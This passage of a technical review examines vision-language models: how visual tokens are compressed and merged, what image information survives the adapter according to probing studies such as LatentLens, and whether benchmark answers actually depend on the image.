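| 0 | 41.0 | 37.7 | 63.6 | 41.7 |

A single token supplies about 70% of what the image adds on VQAv2, but only about 30% on TextVQA. The TextVQA score without an image is probably high because LLaVA's version of the test includes words that a separate text-recognition program found in the picture. ScienceQA scores hardly depend on the image, so any amount of compression will look harmless on a benchmark like that.

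The advice to use one token also leaves out the image encoder's computation, which Li, Goyal and colleagues treat as fixed and ignore. CLIP's ViT-L has about 0.3 billion parameters and processes 577 vectors for a 336-pixel image, which takes roughly 175 billion multiplications. Processing one visual token in a 7-billion-parameter language model takes about 7 billion. Once only a handful of tokens remain, removing more saves little of the total computation.

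The best number of visual tokens also depends on how good the compression is. With PruMerge, which discards patches without any training, a new fit gave 0.077 for α and 0.041 for β. With these values, the formula above gives about 57 visual tokens for the 50-token question instead of 12.

### Slicing a large image

At high resolution, the encoder itself takes substantial time to run. *FastVLM* (Vasu, Faghri and colleagues, 2025) treats this time separately from the number of tokens, since a system can have a slow encoder and still pass few tokens to the language model.

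Slicing the image, as LLaVA-1.5-HD does, limits the encoder's work. If an image is cut into six slices of n patches each, encoding it whole takes (6n)² = 36n² comparisons between patches in every attention layer, while encoding the six slices and a shrunken copy of the whole image separately takes 7n². Many developers see slicing as a compromise, because patches in different slices can't attend to each other inside the encoder.

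Fang and colleagues compared the two methods using the MLP adapter and the same limit on visual tokens, and found that slicing also gives better answers.

| Patches per token | Training samples | Whole image | Slices | Gain | Gain on OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4M | 70.1 | 70.6 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 8M | 72.1 | 73.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 4M | 67.7 | 68.2 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 8M | 68.9 | 70.6 | 1.7 | 5.5 |

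Most of the benefit of using slices is in reading. With 4 million samples, the average of the other seven benchmarks is slightly lower with slices than without. With 8 million samples, the average is 0.8 and 1.2 points higher with slices, though in the four-patch case the increase comes entirely from a seven-point gain on HallusionBench.

Fang and colleagues suggest that an encoder limited to one slice focuses on small patterns such as letters, which in a whole image compete with everything else. Slicing might instead help because SigLIP 2 had little training on large images. To check, they switched to MoonViT, an encoder trained on images at their original sizes, and slicing still won by 1.3 points with 8 million samples and 1.4 with 16 million. When they also allowed four times as many slices, the sliced model improved from 70.6 to 71.0, while the whole-image model stayed at 68.8.

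Slicing still splits objects that cross a border, and these averages may not reflect that weakness. Fang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but none of their eight benchmarks is designed to measure it.

### Compression inside the encoder

Merging patches in the adapter doesn't reduce the encoder's work, so LLaVA-UHD v4 moves part of the merging into the encoder. After the sixth layer, the four patches in each 2×2 block attend to one another, and a small MLP turns their joined vectors into one vector of the original width. The remaining layers process a quarter as many vectors. The adapter then merges 2×2 blocks again, so the language model gets one token for every 16 patches.

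A new module with random weights in the middle of a trained encoder would give the next layer vectors unlike any it had processed before. Fang and colleagues therefore copy the weights from the sixth layer. They set up the MLP so that, before any further training, it applies that layer's feed-forward network to each of the four patches and averages the results:

output = ¼ · [F(y₁) + F(y₂) + F(y₃) + F(y₄)]

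F is the sixth layer's feed-forward network, and y₁ to y₄ are the four patch vectors after the attention step. The module adds the plain average of the four vectors to this. During training, the module can then move away from averaging and treat the four positions differently.

The change cuts the encoder's computation by 55.8%, from 3,555 billion operations per slice to 1,573 billion. LLaVA-UHD v4 compares it with doing all the merging after the encoder, using the same data and the same number of tokens.

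| Training samples | Merging after the encoder | Merging partly inside | OCRBench, after | OCRBench, partly inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 68.2 | 67.4 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| 8M | 70.6 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 76.7 |
| 16M | 72.5 | 73.1 | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| 32M | 74.2 | 73.5 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| 64M | 76.2 | 75.6 | 86.7 | 85.9 |

With less than half the encoder computation, the average over the eight benchmarks drops by only about 0.3 points across the five data sizes. Text reading drops more, with OCRBench lower at four of the five sizes, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. This fits the scaling result that compression hurts text reading first.

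The careful starting weights made only a small difference. With 8 million samples, plain averaging at the same layer scored 69.6 and a randomly initialised MLP 69.8, compared with 70.7 for the full design. The layer where merging happens can matter far more. Moving it from the sixth layer to the ninth or fifteenth barely changed accuracy (70.3 and 70.4) and saved less computation, but moving it to the third layer lowered the average to 39.7. Fang and colleagues think the first few layers have not yet formed features that can be merged safely. Because the drop is so sudden, it could also be that training failed at that one setting, and testing the fourth and fifth layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

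## What image information survives the adapter

Benchmark scores can show that one adapter works better than another, but not where an error arose. If a model misreads the number on a bus, the image encoder may have missed it, the adapter may have dropped it, or the language model may have received it and failed to use it. Several research groups have therefore examined the image vectors before and after the adapter and inside the language model. They disagree about whether the adapter turns image patches into something like words or the language model does this later.

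### What a probe can establish

A probe tests whether a network's internal vectors contain a particular kind of information. Usually, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property of an image, such as the colour of a bus, from the vectors alone. If the classifier does well on new images, the vectors contain information about the colour.

If the classifier fails, that proves much less, because the colour may be present in a form it can't extract, or it may have had too little training data. A linear probe, which computes only weighted sums, will miss information that a deep network could find. But a deep network may also extract information that the language model can't, so its success is weaker evidence that the language model can easily use that information.

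Even a successful linear probe doesn't show that the model uses the colour when it answers. To test that, researchers have to alter the image or the vectors and check whether the answer changes.

An adapter can't add information about the image, but it can make existing information easier to use, so a simple probe may perform better on the adapter's output than on its input.

### Neighbours before and after the adapter

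Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, studied three adapters: LLaVA's two-layer MLP, the resampler of Idefics2 and the patch merging of Qwen2.5-VL. For their first measure, they averaged each image's vectors into one and listed the k images with the most similar averages. They did this with the vectors from before the adapter and again with those from after it, then calculated

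overlap = (images that appear in both lists) / k

Neighbour overlap is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that stay the same after the adapter. If two of a photograph's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 2/3. On three sets of images, the overlap was around half for LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth for Qwen2.5-VL.

They also tested whether the change matters in practice by using the vectors to search a collection of photographs for other birds of the same species.

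| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours kept (bird photographs) | 40% | 39% | 8% |
| Same species among the five nearest, before the adapter | 21.8% | 30.8% | 11.7% |
| Same species among the five nearest, after the adapter | 17.2% | 25.3% | 26.4% |

The search's success rate fell after the adapter for LLaVA and Idefics2, but more than doubled for Qwen2.5-VL, which had kept the fewest neighbours. (The paper's text reports a 41.4% drop for LLaVA, but the scores in its table give 21%.) Much of Qwen's gain depends on how one compares the vectors. The table uses straight-line distance. With the inner product, Qwen's success rate was already 24.2% before the adapter and rose only to 26.7% after it.

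An adapter can change which images are neighbours without losing any information. Suppose each vector had two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, and an adapter multiplied the colour number by ten. Images of the same colour would become neighbours instead of images of the same shape, but dividing by ten would restore the original vectors exactly. The overlap score therefore measures how much an adapter rearranges images. Li, Tang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's adapter rearranges them so much because Alibaba trained the encoder further as part of the whole model, while LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen.

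### Rebuilding the encoder's vectors

The other measure in *Lost in Embeddings* addresses loss more directly. For each model, the researchers trained a second network to take the adapter's output and reconstruct the encoder's original patch vectors. The error for a patch is the squared distance between its original and reconstructed vectors. Because each patch has its own error, they could map where in the image the reconstruction failed.

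They then compared the errors with the quality of each model's captions, measured by CIDEr score. The last row shows the correlation between the ranking of images by error and their ranking by caption score. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher error always goes with a worse caption.

| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reconstruction error on COCO | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |
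| Caption score, quarter of images with the lowest error | 87.0 | 66.1 | 13.6 |
| Caption score, quarter with the highest error | 74.0 | 40.8 | 12.5 |
| Rank correlation | −0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |

The researchers had scaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation, so a network that always guessed the average vector would have an error of about 1. For LLaVA the error was 0.087, so the network recovered roughly 90% of the variation in the patch vectors. This shows that most of the information CLIP supplies gets through the MLP.

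Qwen's error was 1.069 on all five datasets tested, slightly worse than guessing the average. The network probably failed to learn the task, in which case the number is almost no evidence about Qwen's adapter. The vector sizes also suggest this failure. Qwen's error was higher than Idefics2's, even though its adapter shrinks the image data less, from about 737,000 numbers per image to 516,000, compared with 664,000 to 262,000 in Idefics2.

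The reconstruction error depends heavily on the type of reconstruction network. For LLaVA, replacing the three-layer MLP with a transformer raised the error on one dataset from 0.050 to 0.237. The researchers had used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, so the three errors in the table aren't comparable. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether a high error comes from the adapter or from the reconstruction network.

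Comparisons within one model are safer, and in these the error predicts failures to some extent. Annotators had marked the part of each VizWiz photograph that contains the answer, and LLaVA was less accurate when the error in that part was high. Error elsewhere in the picture showed no such relationship. For Idefics2, high error anywhere in the picture was associated with wrong answers, and for Qwen2.5-VL there was no clear relationship. In one photograph, LLaVA had to read the fifth number in a row, an 8, and answered "18". Several patches covering the 8 were among the ten with the highest error.

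The paper's abstract overstates the evidence when it says that high loss "reliably" predicts where models struggle. The caption correlations are weak, and a correlation doesn't show that the adapter caused the mistakes. The reconstruction networks were trained on COCO photographs, so they would probably do badly on patches with unusual content, such as small print. CLIP and the language model may also perform poorly on the same patches, for reasons unrelated to the adapter.

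### Reading visual tokens as words

If a visual token works like a word, it should lie close to the vectors of suitable words. Researchers have usually checked this by comparing the token with the language model's embedding table, or by applying the model's output layer to the token and reading off the most probable words, a method known as the logit lens.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that both comparisons use the wrong reference. An entry in the embedding table has no context, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" also reflects the surrounding words. The image encoder has already combined each patch with information from the rest of the picture, so a patch vector may resemble the vector of a word in context more than an entry in the embedding table.

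Their method works as follows:

1. They run about 3 million short descriptions from Visual Genome through the language model and store the vectors of the words at eight different layers.
2. They take a visual token from any layer and find the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. GPT-5 looks at the image, with the token's region marked, and decides whether any of the five words fits.

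For a patch showing a clock tower, the nearest vector might be the one for "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". GPT-5's verdicts matched human verdicts in 84% of 1,020 cases.

The researchers tested 15 models. Nine paired one of three language models with one of three image encoders, and for these the researchers trained only a three-layer MLP adapter. The other six were finished models. Averaged over all the models and the layers examined, 68% of visual tokens were readable with LatentLens, compared with 32% using the embedding table and 24% using the logit lens.

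The logit lens does badly because it uses the output layer, which predicts the next word and so can return a sensible continuation instead of the token's content. In an image of written text, for a token covering the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato".

The share of readable tokens is not a reliable measure of how much image information survives. GPT-5 could accept a word for something elsewhere in the picture or a loosely related idea, although most accepted words named something visible in the patch. A readable token can also lack detail. Models with DINOv2, the encoder trained without text, had tokens about as readable as the others, but their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP.

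The share of readable visual tokens varied more among the finished models, from 86% for the 7-billion-parameter Molmo down to 33–35% for the larger LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL models. In November 2026 the researchers traced the lowest scores to a few stored vectors that were the nearest neighbour of most visual tokens, whatever the image contained. After they rescaled each dimension to remove this effect, about 50–80% of tokens were readable in the affected models.

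### What makes the tokens readable

Krojer and colleagues then changed the training of one model, which connects CLIP to OLMo, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the average number of a token's five nearest words that were the same as in the original model.

| Change | Readable tokens | Same words, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random starting weights | 72.7% | 2.5 |
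| Linear adapter | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained too | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Location task, language model frozen | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| Location task, language model trained | 42.1% | 0.0 |

Replacing the MLP with a single matrix lowered readability by 0.2 points, less than the difference between two random starts. This fits Merullo and colleagues' success with a linear adapter and suggests that visual tokens can resemble words without an MLP's extra layers.

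The training task matters much more. In the location task, the model had to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. Readability dropped by more than 30 points, and none of the original nearest words remained. GPT-5 still accepted only a few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Such words can produce a score of 38%, which is another reason to treat the headline figure of 68% with some caution.

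The visual tokens in the location task may still have contained information about objects, since the model has to recognise the cup to locate it. Captioning trains the adapter to produce vectors that a frozen language model can turn into many different words. Training on a task with two possible answers encourages this much less.

### Information that no word describes

LatentLens can find only information that appears in its text descriptions, and people rarely describe a patch by its vertical position in the image. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs no descriptions, independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which vectors vary independently. They applied it to the visual tokens of 740 COCO photographs in every layer of three models, then examined the 100 tokens with the highest values along each direction.

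LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3 all had directions for objects and for positions. In Qwen3-VL, one direction responded to broccoli and another to zebras, while others responded to black regions or to the upper left of the picture, whatever was there. Position directions became much more common in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL but stayed relatively rare in the other two models.

Directions for objects became rarer between the early and middle layers in all three models. Kitano and colleagues point out that the information may have spread over several directions rather than been lost. Experiments that interfere with the layers suggest that the image matters most in the middle ones.

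### The layers that use the image

In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026), Palacios, Basile and colleagues altered the computation inside trained models in two ways. With attention knockout, they set the attention scores between text positions and visual tokens to −∞ in chosen layers. Softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so the text can't draw on the image in those layers, but the visual tokens can still attend to one another. With layer skipping, they also copied the visual tokens unchanged from the start of a range of layers to its end, so those layers didn't process the image at all.

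The average score on six benchmarks is scaled so that the normal model scores 1 and a model with no image in any layer scores 0. Skipping the first six layers left the score above 0.9. Skipping five layers at a time did the most damage around layer 8 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 16 of 36 in the smaller LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, and layer 12 in InternVL2, another open model. Skipping layers at the very beginning or end did little harm.

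On text-only tasks, by contrast, skipping just a few early layers reduced performance almost to chance. Early layers assemble pieces of words into words and phrases, and visual tokens apparently don't need this step.

In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the language model does some processing of the image before the text uses it. Blocking attention from text to image between about layers 6 and 12 made no difference, but skipping the same layers greatly reduced performance, so the visual tokens must have been changing there in a way that later layers needed. In LLaVA-1.5, the language model processed the image and passed it to the text in the same layers.

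Palacios and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the answers to multiple-choice questions from the vector at the prompt's last position. By layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the probe was about as accurate as the whole model. The logit lens reached that accuracy only in later layers, so the remaining layers seem mostly to convert an answer already present into the right option letter.

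Another experiment repeated visual instruction tuning but trained only the adapter and some of the language model's layers. Scores are percentages of those from full training, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

| | LLaVA-1.5, 7B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers trained | 6 to 16 | 8 to 25 |
| Score, middle layers only | 98.9 | 100.4 |
| Score, all other layers only | 93.7 | 98.0 |
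| Training time, middle layers only | 86% | 76% |

In LLaVA-1.5, training 11 middle layers worked better than training the 21 outer layers. The advantage tended to be larger on benchmarks where removing the image lowers scores most. Training only the outer layers still recovered 94–98% of full performance, so the middle layers are the best place to make changes, but changes to the outer layers can also work.

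Knockout results also need careful interpretation. An early layer can look unimportant because the same visual tokens are available again in the next layer, and blocking attention puts the model in a state that didn't occur in training. The retraining results avoid both problems, which makes the overall conclusion more convincing.

### Whether the adapter or the language model does the translating

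Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, argue that the language model itself relates visual tokens to words. They trained a LLaVA model with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and looked up the words nearest to its visual tokens. At the input, these were unrelated strings such as "_status", with cosine similarities of only about 0.1. At the output, the words often fitted the patch, for example "tail" and "belly" on a picture of a cat. The model was not explicitly trained to produce these matches, since the loss covers only text.

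Kim and colleagues took their examples from a few images and chose two of each token's top three words by hand. They also compared visual tokens at the input with the embedding table, the method LatentLens was designed to improve on. In the LatentLens experiments, fewer than 20% of tokens were readable by that method in models built on Qwen2, compared with 34–62% in models built on OLMo. Kim and colleagues' choice of language model may therefore have made the input look less like words than it would have with another model.

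When compared with contextual vectors, most image tokens are readable as soon as they enter the language model. At that point, the vectors closest to them tend to come from the model's middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, a pattern Krojer and colleagues call the "Mid-Layer Leap". The order of events in training also suggests that the adapter makes the tokens readable. After 1,000 steps with the language model frozen, 67% of tokens were readable in the first two layers examined and only 17% in the deeper ones, which caught up later.

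The evidence that visual tokens hardly change inside the language model is less clear. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced the visual vectors in layers 15–17 of Google's PaliGemma, close to the end, with those from layers 2–4. The output barely changed, which they take as proof that the vectors had changed little between those layers. But Palacios and colleagues could remove the image from the last layers of their models without much effect. By then the text positions may already contain the image information required for the output, so the contents of the visual tokens no longer matter. Putting the early vectors into the middle layers had a larger effect.

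Visual tokens seem to change more inside a language model that was trained on images than inside a frozen one. In the frozen models of the LatentLens study, visual tokens often kept a similarity above 0.8 to their original form through the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL, whose language model Alibaba had trained on images, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10. This agrees with Gröger and colleagues' finding that the PORTAL formula worked when the language model was trained afterwards. A frozen language model needs the adapter to do most of the translating, but a trained one can do much of it itself.

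Some of that work is combining patches rather than translating them. Kim and colleagues trained models in which visual tokens couldn't attend to one another inside the language model. The average score on reading and chart tests fell from 27.4 to 10.7 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and from 31.8 to 27.6 with the 7-billion-parameter version. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs trained on the same data with the same type of MLP adapter. Models with visual tokens in the text sequence beat those that supply image vectors separately to each layer, and the gap was largest on reading and video. Patches can attend to one another inside the language model only when their tokens are in the text sequence, which should help when a word stretches across several patches.

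Rising similarity between visual and text vectors is unreliable evidence of gradual translation. Researchers often measure the similarity of the two groups of vectors and take an increase from layer to layer as a sign that the model is integrating the image. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the adapter's output with random noise of the same size in 13 models. Accuracy on MMBench fell by 38 to 50 points, but scores on four standard similarity measures didn't consistently differ between the noise and the real image. They attribute this to the feed-forward layers, which push all vectors towards a few common directions, whatever the vectors contain.

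LatentLens is less vulnerable to this problem, because a word counts only if it fits the particular patch, and noise would rarely produce a word that fits. After 100 training steps, when the adapter had learned very little, only about 12% of tokens were readable. However, Krojer and colleagues haven't tested whether the words they find for a token affect the model's answers.

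## Whether the answers depend on the image

Probes can show that image information reaches the language model, but not why an answer is wrong. To find the cause, researchers have to bypass or replace the encoder, the adapter or the language model one at a time.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for visual details that CLIP misses. They searched two image collections for pairs that CLIP represents almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 does not (below 0.6). DINOv2 was trained on images alone, so they used it to measure how different two pictures look. They found 150 such pairs and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. In the resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images.

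People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would get both answers right for 25% of the pairs, and of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher than that. GPT-4V was still more than 50 percentage points below people. Models can score under 25% because giving the same answer for both images usually gets no credit for the pair.

Tong and colleagues tested whether the encoder was responsible by adding DINOv2's vectors to two LLaVA models, alternating them with CLIP's in the text sequence.

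| Model | Image vectors | MMVP | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP, 336 pixels | 6.0 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA | CLIP and DINOv2, 224 pixels | 16.7 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, 336 pixels | 24.7 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP and DINOv2, 224 pixels | 28.0 | 86.3 |

The largest increase in the table, from 6.0 to 24.7, came without changing the CLIP encoder. The original LLaVA's low MMVP score was probably due largely to its tendency to answer yes, which better instruction data fixed. Its POPE score is evidence of this tendency, since half of POPE's questions have the answer yes and a model that always answers yes scores 50. Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 raised the MMVP score by only 3.3 points, or five pairs, and the test favored DINOv2 because Tong and colleagues had chosen pairs that it can tell apart.

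A test without any language model gives better evidence against CLIP. The encoders had to match two images with two short descriptions. CLIP at 336 pixels matched both correctly for 20.0% of pairs, and the best newer encoder did so for 39.3%. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two of nine kinds of detail: colour and appearance, and an object's state. LLaVA-1.5 tended to do badly on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7, though over only nine points.

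The language model may be able to make up for some of these weaknesses. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues switched off parts of self-attention in three models built on CLIP. They found that CLIP's vectors, despite their known limits, give the language model semantic information it can read directly.

### A model against its own encoder

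*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares complete vision-language models with their vision encoders alone on six visual tasks. The four main models use the same Vicuna language model and LLaVA-1.5's training data but have different encoders.

In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and a second image has four points labelled A to D. The model has to choose the labelled point that corresponds to the marked one. To get an answer from the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues took the patch vector at the marked point and chose the labelled point whose vector was most similar, which needs no training. Only the depth task, in which the model has to identify which of two objects is closer to the camera, required a small trained network on top of the encoder.

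| Task | Guessing | CLIP alone | Full model with CLIP | Same, blank image | DINOv2 alone | Full model with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point, different light or angle | 25 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
| Same body part or object part | 25 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
| Parts with the same use | 25 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
| Which object is closer | 50 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
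| Matching art style | 50 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 25–33 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 59.8 | 31.5 |

The complete models did far worse than their encoders and often no better than they did with a blank image. They also chose each answer letter about as often with the image as without it, which suggests that they were mostly following preferences for certain letters. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was not the best on any.

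The comparison favours the encoders somewhat. Fu and colleagues' procedure picks out the right patches and compares them, while the complete model has to find the labelled points, relate them across images and understand the instruction. Most of the tasks involve several images, but each of LLaVA-1.5's training conversations has only one, so some of the gap could come from the unfamiliar format.

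Fu and colleagues also put up to ten trainable vectors in front of the prompt and trained them on 1,000 examples of each task, which improved the scores only slightly. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter or the language model separately, training a similar number of weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the highest accuracy on most tasks and removed much of the preference for certain letters. On the first task in the table, the original model would have had to change the letter in 49% of its answers for its letter frequencies to match those of the correct answers. This figure was 12% after fine-tuning the language model, 36% after fine-tuning the adapter and 50% after fine-tuning the encoder.

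Fu and colleagues describe the language model in these systems as frozen during its original training, so it may have been unable to learn such comparisons. But they found a similar gap in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) also found that models don't fully use the image evidence they have. Highlighting the regions that a model's deeper layers pick out as relevant raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training. This couldn't have worked if the evidence had been lost before it reached the language model.

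Results on MMVP suggest that failures come from the encoder, while Fu and colleagues' results suggest that they come from the language model. Both can be true, because the studies tested different cases. Tong and colleagues chose images for MMVP that CLIP confuses, while Fu and colleagues used tasks that strong encoders were already known to do well. Neither set of questions is a representative sample of what users ask, so neither shows which failure is more common in practice.

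### The adapter's share

There is less evidence about the adapter. Fu and colleagues repeated their patch comparisons on the vectors after the adapter and after each layer of the language model. Scores on the three matching tasks and on art style generally held up, apart from some sharp drops in the last layer, so the adapter was not the main problem on these tasks. But this adapter processes each patch separately and keeps the patches in order, so the result is weak evidence about resamplers.

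In the Honeybee comparison, a resampler did much worse than a single matrix on spatial questions. Such experiments change only the adapter, but the language model then trains on that adapter's output, so a low score could mean that the resampler lost the objects' positions or that it kept them in a form the language model hadn't yet learned to use. Reading the positions directly from the resampler's tokens would help to distinguish these explanations.

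Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, designed such tests for basic skills, including counting. They trained probes on the outputs of the encoder, the adapter and the language model, and compared the probes' results with the models' answers.

Another approach is to improve only the visual tokens. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, froze all three parts of a LLaVA model and inserted a small cross-attention module after the adapter. The original model had called a bollard a traffic light, and the modified one named it correctly. A frozen language model can evidently name rare objects when it gets better tokens. But the module had been trained on pictures of those objects, and the system also added a list of likely objects to the prompt, so this result doesn't show that the adapter had lost information.

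### Removing three quarters of the visual tokens

If a benchmark requires close attention to the image, removing most of the image should lower the score sharply. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing without Looking* using POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a certain object is in a photograph. They deleted a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the visual tokens between the adapter and the language model.

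Removing 75% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by only about 3%. The accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did not decline steadily as tokens were removed, and both models were slightly more accurate with 25% of the tokens removed than with all of them.

The models do use the image. When Lan and colleagues replaced the photograph with a black picture, accuracy fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, which is close to guessing. Random deletion does less damage because it leaves a lot of visual information behind. If an object covers ten of LLaVA's 576 patches, less than 2% of the picture, deleting 75% of the tokens at random has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of removing all ten. Tokens from elsewhere may also carry traces of the object, because the encoder has mixed information between patches. POPE is therefore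 a very weak test of whether a compression method preserves fine detail.

Blacking out three quarters of the photograph itself, in one continuous area, lowered POPE accuracy more, by 14 to 19 points. Lan and colleagues consider this a small drop for so much lost image, and some of it comes from reasonable answers being scored as wrong. If the black area covers a dog, "no" is a reasonable answer to whether the image contains one, but the scoring still expects "yes". In a version of the test that also allowed "unknown", LLaVA-1.5 found 61% of the objects that had been in the original photographs, down from 92%, while its accuracy on absent objects hardly changed.

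The tests in which they altered only the object in question are more revealing. They blacked out either its exact shape or a rectangle around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Model | Original | Outline black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
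| InternVL3, 8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

The second column is weak evidence of guessing, because a black shape with the outline of a bus still looks like a bus. The last column is much stronger evidence. Something else has replaced the object, but LLaVA-1.5 still reports the original in 63% of cases, presumably because the rest of the scene suggests it. There were only 117 such images, so the gap between the two Qwen models could be chance, but the gap between Qwen and LLaVA-1.5 is too large to be. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) describes similar behaviour with optical illusions, where many models kept their answer after the visual evidence had changed.

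Accuracy also hides how much a model's confidence changes. Lan and colleagues measured

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

for the first word of the answer. On photographs that contain the object, the average was 4.56, which corresponds to odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of yes. It fell to 1.05 when they replaced the object, or about 3 to 1. The image had a large effect on the probabilities, but often not enough to change the answer.

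These tests don't show which part of the model is at fault. The encoder mixes each patch with its surroundings, so the vectors for a replaced baseball glove might still contain information about baseball from the rest of the picture. The language model could also mention a glove because it has recognised a baseball player.

Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, give another reason to doubt that common benchmarks require close inspection of the image. They replaced some of the language model's learned attention weights with preset values, such as random noise, and scores on most datasets stayed about the same or improved. They conclude that current models use attention inefficiently. The scores may also have held up because many of the questions don't require the model to find a particular place in the image.

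### Models that combine image and text, and models that lean on text

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to measure how much of a model's answer comes from the image, the text or the two together. They used partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two inputs give about an output into four amounts:

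total information = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is information that the image and the text each provide on their own. U₁ comes only from the image and U₂ only from the text. S, the synergy, is available only from the image and the text together.

Suppose an image is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and the question is either "Is this a cat?" or "Is this a dog?" Neither the image nor the question alone indicates whether the answer is yes or no, but together they determine it, so S is one bit and the other three amounts are zero. A model that always answered from the question's wording alone would instead have a high U₂.

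The output here is the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. Xiu and colleagues ran 26 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, first normally, then with the image vectors replaced by matched noise, then with the text vectors replaced. They estimated the four amounts from the three resulting sets of answer probabilities.

R and U₁ were small throughout, and the model families differed mainly in S and U₂. The Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and InternVL3 models had high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian-1 relied more on text. On MMBench, for example, S was 1.11 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 0.17 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Individual models did not always fit this pattern. On medical questions, U₂ was 0.70 for the 34-billion-parameter Cambrian, compared with 0.67 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 0.89 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

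To check the measure, they removed the image and recorded how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell further for models with more synergy, with rank correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. The correlation was weaker on the medical questions (0.40) and on questions about relations between objects (0.46). Lan and colleagues' replacement test gives a similar ordering, although it used newer Qwen models. In that test, Gemma 3 kept reporting the missing object more often than Qwen or InternVL did.

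Low synergy doesn't always mean that an answer is ungrounded. In one example, the models had to identify Massachusetts on a map. Gemma 3 strongly favoured Vermont from the text alone but answered correctly with the map, yet the estimated synergy was zero. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as the image overriding the text rather than combining with it, a distinction that hardly matters to a user who only wants the answer to depend on the map.

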